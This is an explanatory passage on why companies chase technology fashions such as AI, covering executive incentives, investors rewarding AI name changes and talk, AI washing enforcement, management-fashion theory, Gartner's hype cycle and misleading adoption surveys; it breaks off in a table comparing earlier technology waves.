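*Fortune*'s reputation scores may also partly measure how fashionable a company was. Bermiss, Zajac and King argue that management fashions, which the business press helps to set, have shaped how people arrive at the magazine's rankings. Raters in the 1990s may have learned from magazines that a good company has a quality programme. That would be close to what the theory of legitimacy predicts, but the finding might then apply less to customers, suppliers or recruits who never read those magazines.

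The pay results are more doubtful. *CEO Compensation and Information Technology* studied more than 2,500 companies between 1992 and 2006 and found that chief executives' pay rose with the share of a company's capital that was information technology. The pay increase that Wang observed might therefore come from investing in technology of any kind. For instance, running a company that depends on data may require skills that many employers want, which would raise the pay of executives who have them.

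Admiration on its own may even lower pay. Focke, Maug and Niessen-Ruenzi (2016), in *The impact of firm prestige on executive compensation*, found that chief executives of companies on *Fortune*'s most admired list earned about 8% less than others. One of their methods compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, which makes a common cause less likely. They suggest that executives accept less money in return for the status and career prospects of a prestigious company. This is consistent with Staw and Epstein's finding that the extra pay did not come through reputation. It also suggests that an executive whose fashionable purchase makes the company more admired may receive part of the reward as prestige.

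Researchers could use a similar cut-off to test whether publicity about adopting AI affects executives' pay. If a magazine published a list of the 50 leading adopters, researchers could compare the later pay of chief executives whose companies narrowly made the list with that of chief executives whose companies narrowly missed it. These companies would have used AI to nearly the same extent, so any difference in pay would probably come from the publicity.

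### Narcissists and optimists

Chief executives differ in how much they want these rewards. *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities* (Gerstner, König and colleagues, 2013) studied how large pharmaceutical companies responded to biotechnology between 1980 and 2008. Biotechnology was *discontinuous* for these companies because it departed sharply from the chemistry they had built their business on.

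According to The Conference Board (2013), narcissistic chief executives were more likely than others to act boldly, for example by buying biotechnology companies, when public interest in the field was high. When interest was low, they were no more likely to do so. The explanation is that people who crave admiration take risks when an audience is likely to notice. The researchers did not give the executives personality tests, but inferred narcissism from signs such as how prominently each one featured in the annual report.

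In 2015, after that summary appeared, Gerstner and colleagues acknowledged errors in the statistical models for their first two hypotheses. Retraction Watch's *Paper on narcissistic CEOs earns big correction* described the correction as lengthy but reported that the main idea still held. The direction of the finding is therefore more reliable than any particular number in the original paper. The finding may also reflect selection, since a board that already wants to enter biotechnology may look for a flamboyant leader.

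Unlike narcissists, overconfident executives would invest even if nobody were watching, because they overestimate the odds of success. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh identified them partly by whether they kept valuable stock options they could have cashed in, which is a heavy bet that the share price will rise further. Between 1993 and 2003, companies led by overconfident executives spent more on innovation, obtained more patents and got more innovation out of each dollar of research, although their share prices were also more volatile. The gains in innovation appeared only in innovative industries.

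Boards might therefore have good reason to hire an optimist. An executive who correctly sees that a project has a 30% chance of success may refuse to start it, even when a cheap pilot would make it worthwhile. An overconfident executive will start it, but may also keep going after the pilot fails, which makes the pilot pointless. The patents in the study came from companies developing new technology, so an insurer that buys AI from a supplier may get the optimist's higher spending without the inventions.

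These motives lead to different behaviour. An executive worried about reputation will probably wait until a respected competitor has bought the technology. A narcissist would rather buy first, provided the press is interested. An optimist may invest heavily in something that nobody else finds exciting. Narcissists and optimists could therefore start a wave of adoption that executives worried about reputation join later.

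### Pressure over AI in 2026

Half of the 640 chief executives surveyed by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group for *AI Radar 2026* (2026) said that their job security depended on getting AI "right" by 2026, in both investment and strategy. The survey, which covered 2,360 executives in 16 markets, also found that 72% of the chief executives were the main decision-maker on AI in their organisation, twice the share of a year earlier.

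The survey question doesn't define "right", so a chief executive who answered yes might fear dismissal for investing too little, wasting money, or choosing the wrong supplier. Yet in *CEOs Are Taking Charge of AI*, a weekly brief, BCG reported that half "say that their job is on the line if AI does not pay off". That is a stronger claim than the one respondents agreed to, because a chief executive who thought the right strategy was to spend very little until 2027 could also have answered yes.

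BCG ran the survey and advises companies on AI, so it benefits when chief executives feel that their jobs depend on AI. By contrast, a university institute paid for part of Staw and Epstein's research, and the US National Science Foundation paid for part of Wang's. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), the vast majority of the survey's respondents worked for companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Outsiders watch the chief executives of such companies closely, so the owner of a 30-person firm may not feel the same pressure.

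In the same survey, 82% of chief executives were more optimistic about AI's returns than a year before, and about 90% expected AI agents to produce measurable returns in 2026. Most of them may sincerely believe in the investment, and fear for their jobs may only add to the urgency. But someone whose job depends on a project also has a reason to believe in it, so their optimism isn't independent evidence that the returns will come.

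Computer Weekly's *CEOs are taking the lead on AI initiatives* reported that 94% of the chief executives surveyed would continue to invest even if returns took time. They may be showing the patience that the J-curve calls for, or few of them may be prepared to stop, in which case their pilots are the first stage of a longer commitment. The survey can't distinguish the two, because the chief executives weren't asked what result would persuade them to give up. If a chief executive's job depends on AI succeeding, admitting that a project has failed puts that job at risk, and they can delay that risk by giving the project another year.

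How executives are paid can add to the pressure. Suppose Marlow's competitor Brock is listed on the stock market, and its chief executive holds options to buy shares at today's price of $100. A risky AI plan will take the share price to $130 or $60, with equal odds. Shareholders lose an average of $5 a share. The chief executive gains $30 per option if the plan works and nothing if it fails, an average of $15. *Executive Compensation and Strategic Risk-Taking in IT* (Xue, Ray and Zhao, 2013) examined whether such incentives lead companies to take more aggressive risks with information technology. But options reward risk in general, so they would encourage an unfashionable gamble just as much.

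A bonus tied directly to AI could have a stronger effect, depending on what it rewards. If Marlow's board offered its chief executive $100,000 for getting 80% of claims handlers to use the assistant every week, the chief executive could earn it by ordering them to log in. The board could instead pay the bonus for reaching the 230 claims per handler that the reorganisation is supposed to deliver, measured a year after it is finished. The chief executive would then have a reason to find out early whether the assistant helps, and to stop paying for it if it doesn't.

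## Do investors reward companies for following the trend?

A chief executive who holds shares can profit as soon as investors like a plan, long before anyone knows whether it works. This gives the executive a reason to choose whatever investors currently like, a practice economists call *catering*. Lamont explains in *Name changes as a bubble symptom* that if investors pay more for companies with some characteristic, companies will try to acquire that characteristic.

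Suppose Brock, the listed insurer, has 10 million shares worth $100 each. An AI project would cost $50 million and bring in only $40 million, but excited investors expect it to bring in $90 million. When Brock announces the project, its market value rises by $40 million, or $4 a share. Once investors see the results, the price falls to $99. An executive who sold at $104 gains $4 a share, a shareholder who held throughout loses $1, and one who bought after the announcement loses $5.

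Jeremy Stein analysed this conflict in *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World* (1996). Managers who care about today's share price should judge a project by what investors think it is worth, whereas those who care about long-run value should use their own estimate. Patient managers can still take advantage of overpriced shares by selling new ones and putting the money in the bank, without having to spend it on a bad project.

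Overpriced shares can also pay for something useful. To raise $50 million, Brock must sell 500,000 new shares at $100 but only 400,000 at $125. The higher price may let it fund a good project it could not otherwise afford, at the expense of whoever buys the shares. Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh found in *Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness* that overvalued companies spent more on research and produced more patents, including more original ones. Customers and other companies share the benefits of an invention, so a project can do good even if its investors lose money. This defence of overpricing hardly applies to an insurer that buys the same assistant as everyone else, and it does not apply to a company that only changes its name.

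### Internet names

Name changes are a good test of catering because they cost little and don't change the business by themselves. Lamont quotes Burton Malkiel's account of an early example, American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door. Around 1960, when investors were eager for space and electronics stocks, the company renamed itself Space-Tone and sold shares at 2, which rose to 14 within weeks.

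Researchers measure such reactions with an *event study*. They calculate each share's *abnormal return*, its actual return minus the return they would have expected without the news. If Brock's shares rise 6% in the week of an announcement while similar insurers' shares rise 2%, Brock's abnormal return is about 4%. Averaging across many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news. An event study measures what investors believed at the time, which may differ from what the news was worth.

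Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau used this method in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) to study 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999. The average abnormal return was 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Bosch and Hirschey found in 1989 that companies changing their names for various reasons gained 1.62% over 21 days, too little to distinguish from chance.

Companies that changed their names gained about as much whether or not they had much to do with the internet. This suggests investors were not just responding to real news, even though a new name often comes with a new strategy. Rau concludes that in hot markets investors buy companies with "even a vague connection to the hot industry". They sometimes buy companies with no connection at all. Lamont describes how shares in Greenland Technologies, a machinery company in New Jersey, rose and fell in response to political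 news about Greenland.

Cooper and colleagues found no decline after the announcements and called the increase in value permanent. But according to Financial Mail (2026), the name changes they studied ended in July 1999, and the companies kept their gains only until internet shares crashed. Nearly all of the 95 companies traded outside the major exchanges, where it can be hard to sell many shares without pushing the price down, so some owners may never have been able to turn their 74% gain into cash.

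### Blockchain plans

The gains from blockchain, the shared digital record behind Bitcoin, disappeared much faster. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues studied the first mention of blockchain or cryptocurrency by each of 82 listed US companies in an 8-K, the form for reporting important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They called a company "speculative" if it had only a vague plan and "existing" if it had a product or some other real commitment.

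*Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that speculative companies, which had no real blockchain project to show, had positive abnormal returns in the seven days around their announcements but lost most of the gain over the next 30 days. Shares of existing companies, which had real projects, barely moved. The researchers suggest that investors already knew about those projects.

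CXO Advisory summarises a similar study by Autore, Clarke and Jiang of 207 companies that announced blockchain investments between 2008 and early 2018. The companies' shares gained an abnormal 15% and then lost 10% over the following month, leaving a net abnormal gain of about 4%. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, looked only at companies that put "blockchain" or "bitcoin" in their names. Their abnormal returns were positive for two months but had turned negative after five.

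The timing makes these reversals harder to interpret. Many companies made their announcements in the last quarter of 2017, and Bitcoin's price peaked that December. Cheng and colleagues found that investors reacted more strongly when Bitcoin was doing well, so part of the later fall may reflect the end of the boom rather than investors changing their minds about particular companies.

The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. Lamont says its share price rose almost 300%, while the law firm Willkie (2021) says it rose 388% on the day of the announcement. The blockchain business never became operational. Nasdaq delisted the shares in 2018, and the SEC cancelled their registration in 2021 after the company failed to file financial reports for years, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto-Craze Icon Long Blockchain Has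 Shares Delisted by SEC*.

The SEC (2021) accused Eric Watson, who had helped to drive the change of business, of tipping off a friend before the announcement. Willkie reports that one of the three defendants bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within hours of it, for a profit of $162,500.

### AI names

In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced that it would rent out computing power for AI and rename itself NewBird AI. It had $50 million in new financing but, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, no experience of AI or data centres. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million, a gain of more than twice the new financing. In Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026), the investment manager Mark Malek suggests that Allbirds hoped to attract some of the money flowing into AI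 infrastructure.

Excitement about AI was only one cause of the jump. According to McGraw Hill's *Allbirds Laces up to Take on AI in Dramatic Pivot* (2026), some investors had bet that the shares would fall, and the rising price forced them to buy, which pushed it up further. The shares fell quickly over the following days.

Most companies that take AI names get no such jump in their share price. Lamont counted 33 of these companies on major US exchanges since 2023, including 17 in 2025. Lamont knew of no spectacular rises among them before Allbirds and another tiny company, Myseum, whose shares rose 129% when it became Myseum.AI. Lamont thinks such cases are a minor symptom of a bubble, since very small companies' shares often behave strangely.

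*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026) reports that 28 companies that had rebranded or moved into AI were worth a combined $8.7 billion more at their peaks than in the week before the change, an increase of 106%. More than half of that gain had gone by July 2026. But measuring each volatile share at its peak makes both the rise and the later fall look large. Only seven of the 28 were worth less than before they rebranded, and a few, such as former cryptocurrency miners that already ran data centres, had a plausible new business. The totals also don't show how much these companies would have gained anyway in a rising market.

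### Talking about AI and hiring for it

Large companies rarely rename themselves, but their executives can talk about AI on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results to investors. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* reports that the number of sentences mentioning AI on these calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release.

The data company FactSet compares the share prices of S&P 500 companies whose executives mentioned AI on their latest earnings call with those of companies whose executives didn't. Fortune (2025) reported FactSet's figures for 2025, and FactSet published newer ones in March and June 2026.

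| Rise in share price | AI mentioned | AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to early December 2025 (average) | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| End of 2025 to 10 March 2026 (average) | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| End of 2025 to June 2026 (average) | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| End of 2025 to June 2026 (median) | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The gap reversed in early 2026 and then reversed again. By June, a few very large gains had raised the average for companies that mentioned AI, but the typical one had done slightly worse than the typical company that didn't. These figures don't measure how investors reacted to the calls, because they include price changes from months earlier and because technology companies are especially likely to mention AI. The weak start to 2026 also isn't good evidence that investors were punishing companies for spending on AI, since an executive can mention AI without the company spending anything on it.

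*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what executives told investors with whom their companies employed, using 721 listed US companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. It measured how much of executives' prepared remarks concerned developing AI in-house, and what share of jobs involved AI. Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, mostly because large, well-funded companies did more of both. But when a company talked more about AI than it had before, it did not go on to hire more AI staff over the next two years, although before 2019 it usually had.

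In updated results from 2026, Li found that companies with one standard deviation more AI talk gained an extra 0.2% in the three days around the call, but within a year the effect had turned into a loss of 1.9%. Companies with one standard deviation more AI staff had no immediate gain, but gained an extra 9.3% over 12 months. The hiring may not have caused that gain, since companies with good prospects can more easily afford specialists.

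The loss depends partly on what counts as talk. The newer results cover plans, while the 2025 version counted only AI investment that executives described as under way. In that version, talk was still associated with higher returns up to a year later, and the penalty fell on companies that hired no AI staff in the following year. Neither version provides much evidence about a company like Marlow, which can benefit from a supplier's AI assistant without employing AI specialists.

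Li also found signs that executives talk about AI to raise the share price. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain, but they did not increase their AI hiring significantly more. Companies about to sell new shares also talked much more about AI without hiring more, and investors reacted about seven times as strongly to such talk then as at other times.

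Specialist investors were more skeptical of talk alone. More AI-focused funds held a company's shares when its executives talked about AI, but this difference almost disappeared if the company employed no AI staff over the following year.

### Which companies gain when AI advances?

Investors also revalue companies that have made no announcement. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies within each country by how closely their share prices follow a common AI factor, after adjusting for movements in the national market. The most exposed fifth earned higher returns than the least exposed fifth. The gap widened around the release of major AI models, although much of it built up gradually at other times. A share price can follow the AI factor because investors associate the company with AI, so this exposure doesn't measure how much the company uses AI or earns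 from it.

Advances in AI can even lower the share prices of companies that sell it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how markets reacted to strong models from two Chinese developers, R1 and the later Kimi K3. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in a competing developer, Zhipu AI, fell 35.1%. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop models but have other large businesses, suffered no significant losses. Other important news broke around the same time, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, investors seem to have distinguished between companies that depended on selling models and companies that could profit from using them.

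### When talk becomes AI washing

*AI washing* means exaggerating to investors or customers how much a company uses or invests in AI. In Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026), the consultant Carrie Osman partly blames boards under pressure to "do something with AI" for it.

In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 after saying that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well, a capability it had never built. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and advertising AI-driven forecasts.

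In later cases, people were doing work that a company attributed to AI. Presto Automation sold drive-through restaurants a voice-ordering system that it claimed removed the need for staff to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that most orders had needed human help. Three months later, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, but the prosecutors said contract workers were doing it by hand.

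The authorities could check these claims against what the systems did. Proving that a plan was never serious is harder, so an executive can promise to invest in AI, benefit from the rise in the share price and do very little. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), even companies that believe in their strategy can face legal trouble if they promise more than they can show.

Competition could make companies exaggerate their use of AI or play it down. A company that has fallen behind may want to look modern, while one with a valuable system may keep quiet so that rivals don't copy it. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls keeping quiet *AI hushing* and tests which response is more common under competitive pressure. Each year, Ju sorted companies and their peers into ten ranks, from lowest to highest, by how much they wrote in their annual reports about AI investments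 they had already made, and again by the share of their employees with AI skills. A company in rank 9 for writing and rank 4 for staff would score +5, which suggests exaggeration, or *AI washing*. A negative score suggests hushing.

Ju measured pressure by comparing competitors' research spending over the past five years with the company's own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products. Companies under more pressure employed more AI staff, but their writing about AI increased more. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure raised the score by 0.78, less than one rank. The result held when Ju looked only at pressure from research tax credits in competitors' home states, which makes it more likely that pressure was the cause.

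A high score doesn't prove that a company lied. A company that buys its AI from a supplier needs few specialists, so it could score +5 even if it described its AI accurately. And if every company in an industry exaggerated equally, their ranks would not change, so the measure would not detect the exaggeration.

According to a newer abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race*, the effect disappears among companies with strong reasons to protect their secrets. Companies that exaggerated their AI investment under pressure raised more capital than those that reported it accurately, but ran less efficiently.

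## Who persuades companies that a technology is the next big thing?

Before a company copies a rival's purchase or boasts about it to investors, someone has to make the technology sound worth buying. In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson describes how fashion setters, including consultants, management gurus, the business press and business schools, compete to do this. They always have customers because no idea looks modern for long, and management would seem to have stopped making progress if everyone kept believing in the same technique.

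### How an idea becomes fashionable

Abrahamson adapts a theory of how publishers, record companies and film studios produce hits to management techniques. He suspects that the creator of a technique is usually a manager with a problem to solve. Fashion setters select a few of the many techniques available, much as talent scouts pick a few singers. They then develop an argument for each and spread it through books, magazines, conferences and courses.

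Fashion setters must convince managers that a problem is urgent and that their technique is the best way to solve it. Some rely on careful research. Others frighten managers with the prospect of failure, or point to a successful company that uses the technique. Abrahamson mocks the argument that American companies should adopt quality circles and expect an economic miracle because Japanese companies used them during Japan's.

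Few ideas catch on. Thomas Davenport, who helped introduce business process reengineering in the early 1990s, said that people like him "just kind of throw this stuff against the wall" and that only some of it sticks (quoted in Wang, 2009, *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*).

An idea has a better chance of catching on if managers already want something like it. Abrahamson thinks this demand comes partly from real problems, such as increased competition or customers who have become fussier about quality. It also has psychological causes. Managers who have had several bad years may put unrealistic hopes in a new method, and managers may want to stand out from most of their peers without looking eccentric. Admired companies may also drop a technique once less admired ones have copied it, because it no longer sets them apart. A company could therefore abandon a technology for reasons unrelated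 to its results.

Some of Abrahamson's readers objected to the idea that psychology had any influence on which techniques became popular. Others congratulated him on exposing unethical consultants. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) replied that both groups had missed his main point, that fashions need serious attention because they are "not only sociopsychological phenomena".

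The two kinds of demand should come from different buyers. If insurers buy AI assistants to clear backlogs of claims, the insurers with the longest backlogs should be the most eager. If they buy out of frustration, a bad year should make them more eager for whatever is in fashion, whether or not it addresses what went wrong.

### A story about what the technology is for

A new technology often goes on sale before anyone knows how companies will use it. Swanson and Ramiller argued in 1997 that companies can buy it anyway because suppliers, consultants, journalists and early users have developed a shared story about what it is for. They called this story an *organizing vision*.

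According to Wang, such a story gives people a simple way to understand a complicated technology and makes it seem a legitimate answer to an important business problem. It also attracts the money, skills and products that companies need to use the technology.

Suppose Marlow Mutual's directors hear that "AI agents" will handle a claim from the first phone call to the final payment. No insurer has done this yet, but the directors now have a picture of the technology and a reason for adopting it that they can give their shareholders. If enough insurers are interested, software companies will connect the agents to claims systems, and colleges will train people to run the agents. This investment can help make the prediction come true, but the prediction could still be wrong, for example if regulators insist that a person approves every payment.

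No one controls what is said about a new technology. Wang gives the example of customer relationship management, software for keeping track of customers. Siebel Systems once dominated that market, but anyone could write about, promote or criticise the concept. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a promise that doesn't come true, since a supplier has to honour its contract but not what people at conferences said about "agents".

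To test what makes a story about a technology popular, Wang counted the articles published each quarter about enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that links a company's main operations. ERP received more coverage when the press paid more attention to the business problems that promoters said it would solve. Attention to the problem ERP was originally designed for made no difference. Promoters may therefore keep a technology popular by presenting it as a solution to whatever executives are worried about at the time.

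Closely related ideas drew attention away from ERP, though after its popularity peaked, only the newer ones did. Something similar may have happened to generative AI. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, describes how excitement about it gave way to a "frenzy for AI agents" in 2025. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares ‘agentic AI’ the next step function* (2026) reported that agents would overcome the limitations of generative AI used on its own. The shortcomings of one technology thus became part of the argument for the next. The argument may still be right, since a later technology may fix an earlier one's faults.

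### Does the press lead or follow?

Executives can't investigate every technology, so they are more likely to consider one they keep reading about. Wang cites the "airline magazine syndrome", in which a chief executive reads about a technology on a flight and, after landing, demands immediate action from the head of information systems. Abrahamson cites a study by Burns and Wholey, who found that hospitals' adoption of matrix management, in which staff report to two managers, correlated with press coverage of it.

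But journalists also write about what companies are already doing. According to Abrahamson's figures, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees said they had adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982, while the number of articles about them kept growing until 1983. Some of the coverage must therefore have followed adoption. Coverage may have encouraged companies that adopted quality circles later, but the yearly totals can't show whether it did.

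The number of articles fell just as fast, returning to its earlier level by 1986. One estimate put adoption of quality circles at 90% of Fortune 500 companies in the early 1980s, and a later survey found that more than 80% of adopters had abandoned them by 1987. If both figures are right, fewer than one in five Fortune 500 companies still used them.

Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) found that the tone of writing about quality circles also changed, from emotional and enthusiastic while their popularity grew to more reasoned and critical as it fell. If this pattern is common, executives get the most careful advice after most of them have already adopted the technique. Early writers have few results to discuss, so their enthusiasm need not have been dishonest, and it would be fairer to judge them on whether they admitted how little was known.

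Academic journals don't seem to be much of an independent check on hype. Pollach (2021), in *The diffusion of management fads*, followed eight fads, including total quality management and knowledge management, through more than 50 years of academic and practitioner journals. Most rose and fell in both at about the same time. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) found similar short bursts of interest in computing topics. Abrahamson describes a study of writing about corporate culture in which the popular management press influenced the academic press rather than the other way round. When executives see a technology in both a magazine and a scholarly journal, both may therefore reflect the same wave of interest.

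### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how enthusiasm for technologies rises and falls is the hype cycle from Gartner, a company that sells technology research and advice. Gartner began publishing hype cycles in 1995, according to *More than the Hype* (Armour, 2017). Each one is a chart on which analysts place technologies along a five-stage curve that climbs steeply, drops and then rises gently to a level stretch.

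| Stage | What is supposed to happen |
|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | More companies use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Excitement fades as early adopters report poor performance and low returns |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Early adopters start to see benefits, and others learn from them |
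| Plateau of Productivity | The technology has matured and delivers proven benefits |

In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for Gartner's clients, Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote that the chart helps companies decide when to adopt a technology, and that other models of how technologies develop offered little guidance on the early years. If the curve were reliable, Marlow could ignore the excitement at the peak and buy when disappointed rivals were giving up.

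### Do technologies follow the curve?

The curve is hard to test because it is not clear what its height measures. Gartner originally labelled the vertical axis "visibility" but changed this to "expectations" in 2009, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it. A researcher who counts news articles is therefore measuring visibility rather than expectations.

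Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, point out that the hype cycle combines two theories. One describes how people's expectations of a technology overshoot and collapse. The other is the S-curve, which describes how the technology itself improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Since expectations and technical performance are different things, there is no obvious reason for the two curves to join into one smooth line. The recovery that the model shows after the collapse won't happen if the technology never improves.

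Steinert and Leifer also checked the model against a series of Gartner's past reports, because the model strongly influences the technology strategies of large companies. In 2016, Steinert and Dedehayir looked for the model's pattern in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies.

Over 15 years of hype cycles, many technologies appeared once and disappeared too quickly to follow any path. Of those that appeared at least twice, about a third had inconsistent records. Leaving out the ones that vanished makes the curve look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 technologies appear and 40 of them vanish after one edition. If a third of the other 60 have inconsistent records, 40% of all the technologies have consistent ones, compared with 67% when the vanished ones are left out. Even those 40 technologies may not have gone all the way from trigger to plateau.

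A technology may disappear from a Gartner chart because Gartner renamed it or merged it with another, not because it failed. Gartner can also drop a technology too soon. BigDATAwire mocks Gartner for removing generative AI from the 2022 edition of its emerging technologies chart, published shortly before ChatGPT's release.

CIO Wiki reproduces Gartner's statement that a 1999 hype cycle for e-business accurately predicted both the dot-com crash and the later spread of online business. One correct forecast, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence of how often the method works. That chart also covered a single topic over time, whereas most hype cycles show many technologies at one moment. Analysts place each technology on a curve they have already drawn, so the resulting chart is not evidence that any of the technologies will follow it.

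The hype cycle shows a recovery after the slump, which appeals to people whose technology is failing. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, observes that supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain regularly use the curve to present a slump as temporary. Like the productivity J-curve, it can be used to excuse failure, so Marlow would need another reason to expect an improvement.

### Generative AI and agents in 2026

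Gartner's placement of AI on its hype cycle in 2026 depended on what it was classifying. In January, Gartner (2026) put AI as a whole in the Trough of Disillusionment "throughout 2026". In May, according to Hwang's summary of a report in The Register, Gartner assessed 30 generative AI technologies and placed none on the Plateau of Productivity. It placed applications such as coding assistants on the Slope of Enlightenment and said that more than half of their target markets had adopted them. By July, Gartner expected such applications, along with virtual assistants, to reach the plateau soon (*The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*, 2026).

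Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Gartner (2025) had already put them at the peak in its August 2025 chart for AI, but its September 2025 chart of emerging technologies showed them just short of it. The charts cover different sets of technologies, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake, but it suggests that companies shouldn't time a purchase by a technology's exact position.

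Disappointment has not reduced spending. Gartner (2025) reported that expectations of generative AI were falling because so many early trials had failed, yet forecast that spending would rise by 76%. In January 2026, it forecast that spending on AI of all kinds would grow by 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion. In May, Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to 47%, or $2.59 trillion.

Marlow can learn very little from these totals about what other insurers are doing, although an executive could easily read them as evidence that competitors are pouring money into AI. In the January forecast, $1.37 trillion, or 54% of the total, was for infrastructure such as servers and chips, much of which technology companies buy in order to sell AI to others. The May announcement described ordinary companies as "yet to flex" their spending potential.

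The January announcement also predicted that companies in 2026 would mostly get AI from their existing software suppliers rather than through ambitious new projects. If so, the person who persuades Marlow may be the account manager who renews its claims software, and the AI may be an extra charge on a bill the company was already going to pay.

### How a survey can create urgency

Many of the adoption figures that executives see come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. These companies can make readers feel behind without inventing anything, by choosing which questions to ask.

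Gartner's survey of technology executives for 2026 found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, 42% planned to within 12 months, and another 22% planned to in the year after that. A supplier could truthfully write that four in five organisations have deployed agents or plan to within two years, even though five in six have not deployed any. Gartner calls this the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey, but most of that curve consists of plans, and US companies have overestimated their future AI use before.

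A CEO could also truthfully tell IBM that their company was "actively adopting" agents before it had any in use. A Gartner survey used a much stricter measure and found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. In the same survey, about 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, so they could hardly have calculated a return on it.

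BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports Gartner's finding that the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their CEOs were satisfied with the results. The satisfaction figure is based on AI leaders' impressions, and the CEOs themselves might have answered differently.

Who responds to a survey can matter even more than its wording. Suppose 200 of 1,000 insurers use AI, and a supplier sends all 1,000 a questionnaire. Half of the users reply because the subject interests them, but only a tenth of the others do. The supplier receives 100 replies from users and 80 from non-users, and announces that 56% of insurers use AI, when only 20% do. A larger survey would not help if users were still more likely to reply. The supplier would have to find out why the others didn't reply, or correct for the difference in response rates.

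Inflated figures could affect what companies spend. In the European experiment, some companies raised their AI plans in response to figures from a central bank's survey, but executives who trusted a supplier's survey might react the same way.

Other companies also use this research to attract customers. Superhuman, a software company, offers Gartner's report to its readers on a page titled *2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI*. Gartner can profit from caution as well as urgency. In November, Gartner (2026) announced that misjudging AI strategy and losing ground to competitors that use AI had entered the top five in its survey of emerging risks. A company worried about either one has a reason to buy advice.

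### What intermediaries are good for

Marlow would still be worse off without consultants, analysts and journalists. It can't test every product itself, and someone who has watched 50 companies install similar software may know about problems that no single insurer has met yet. Abrahamson defends fashion-setting because it can draw managers' attention to real weaknesses and to techniques that fix them. Some fashions have also rested on solid research from business schools, such as job enrichment, which gives employees more varied and responsible work. He wanted scholars to take a larger part in setting fashions so that managers would learn more from them, though as a business school professor he had an interest in that conclusion.

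Gartner often discourages companies from adopting hyped technologies, though critics blame it for encouraging them. *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (Computer Weekly, June 2026) reported the firm's advice to work on data quality, staff's understanding of AI and the fit with existing processes instead of chasing the latest models. In October, Gartner (2026) repeated a forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. Marlow could use those three reasons as a checklist before starting its own project. The 40% figure is less useful without an estimate of how much the cancelled projects will have cost.

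Marlow can judge an adviser partly by how the adviser earns money. A consultant who will be paid to install the system loses work by recommending against it. One who charges the same fee for either answer has less reason to favour a purchase, though they may still hope for a second contract. Marlow could also ask each adviser which technologies they recommended five years ago and what became of each, including those they no longer mention.

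## What became of earlier waves?

Marlow can check whole waves of technology as well as individual advisers. Companies have been excited about many new technologies and methods, and researchers have had decades to see how some turned out. The seven waves below ended very differently, so the table compares them on the same four questions.

| Wave | What promoters promised | How fast it spread | What was measured | What remained |
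|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories, from 1883 | Lower coal bills | Under 5% of the power for driving US factory machinery in 1899, 78% in 1929 | Much faster growth in output per hour in the 1920s | The normal way to drive machinery |
| Total quality management, 1980s and 1990s | Better quality at lower cost | Over a third of US hospitals by the end of 1993 | Higher operating income among award winners | Many of the methods, seldom the name |
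| Business process reengineering, 1990s | Dramatic gains from redesigning work | 69% of US companies by 1994, in a consultancy's survey | Poor ratings from executives, no reliable success rate | The idea of changing work along with software |
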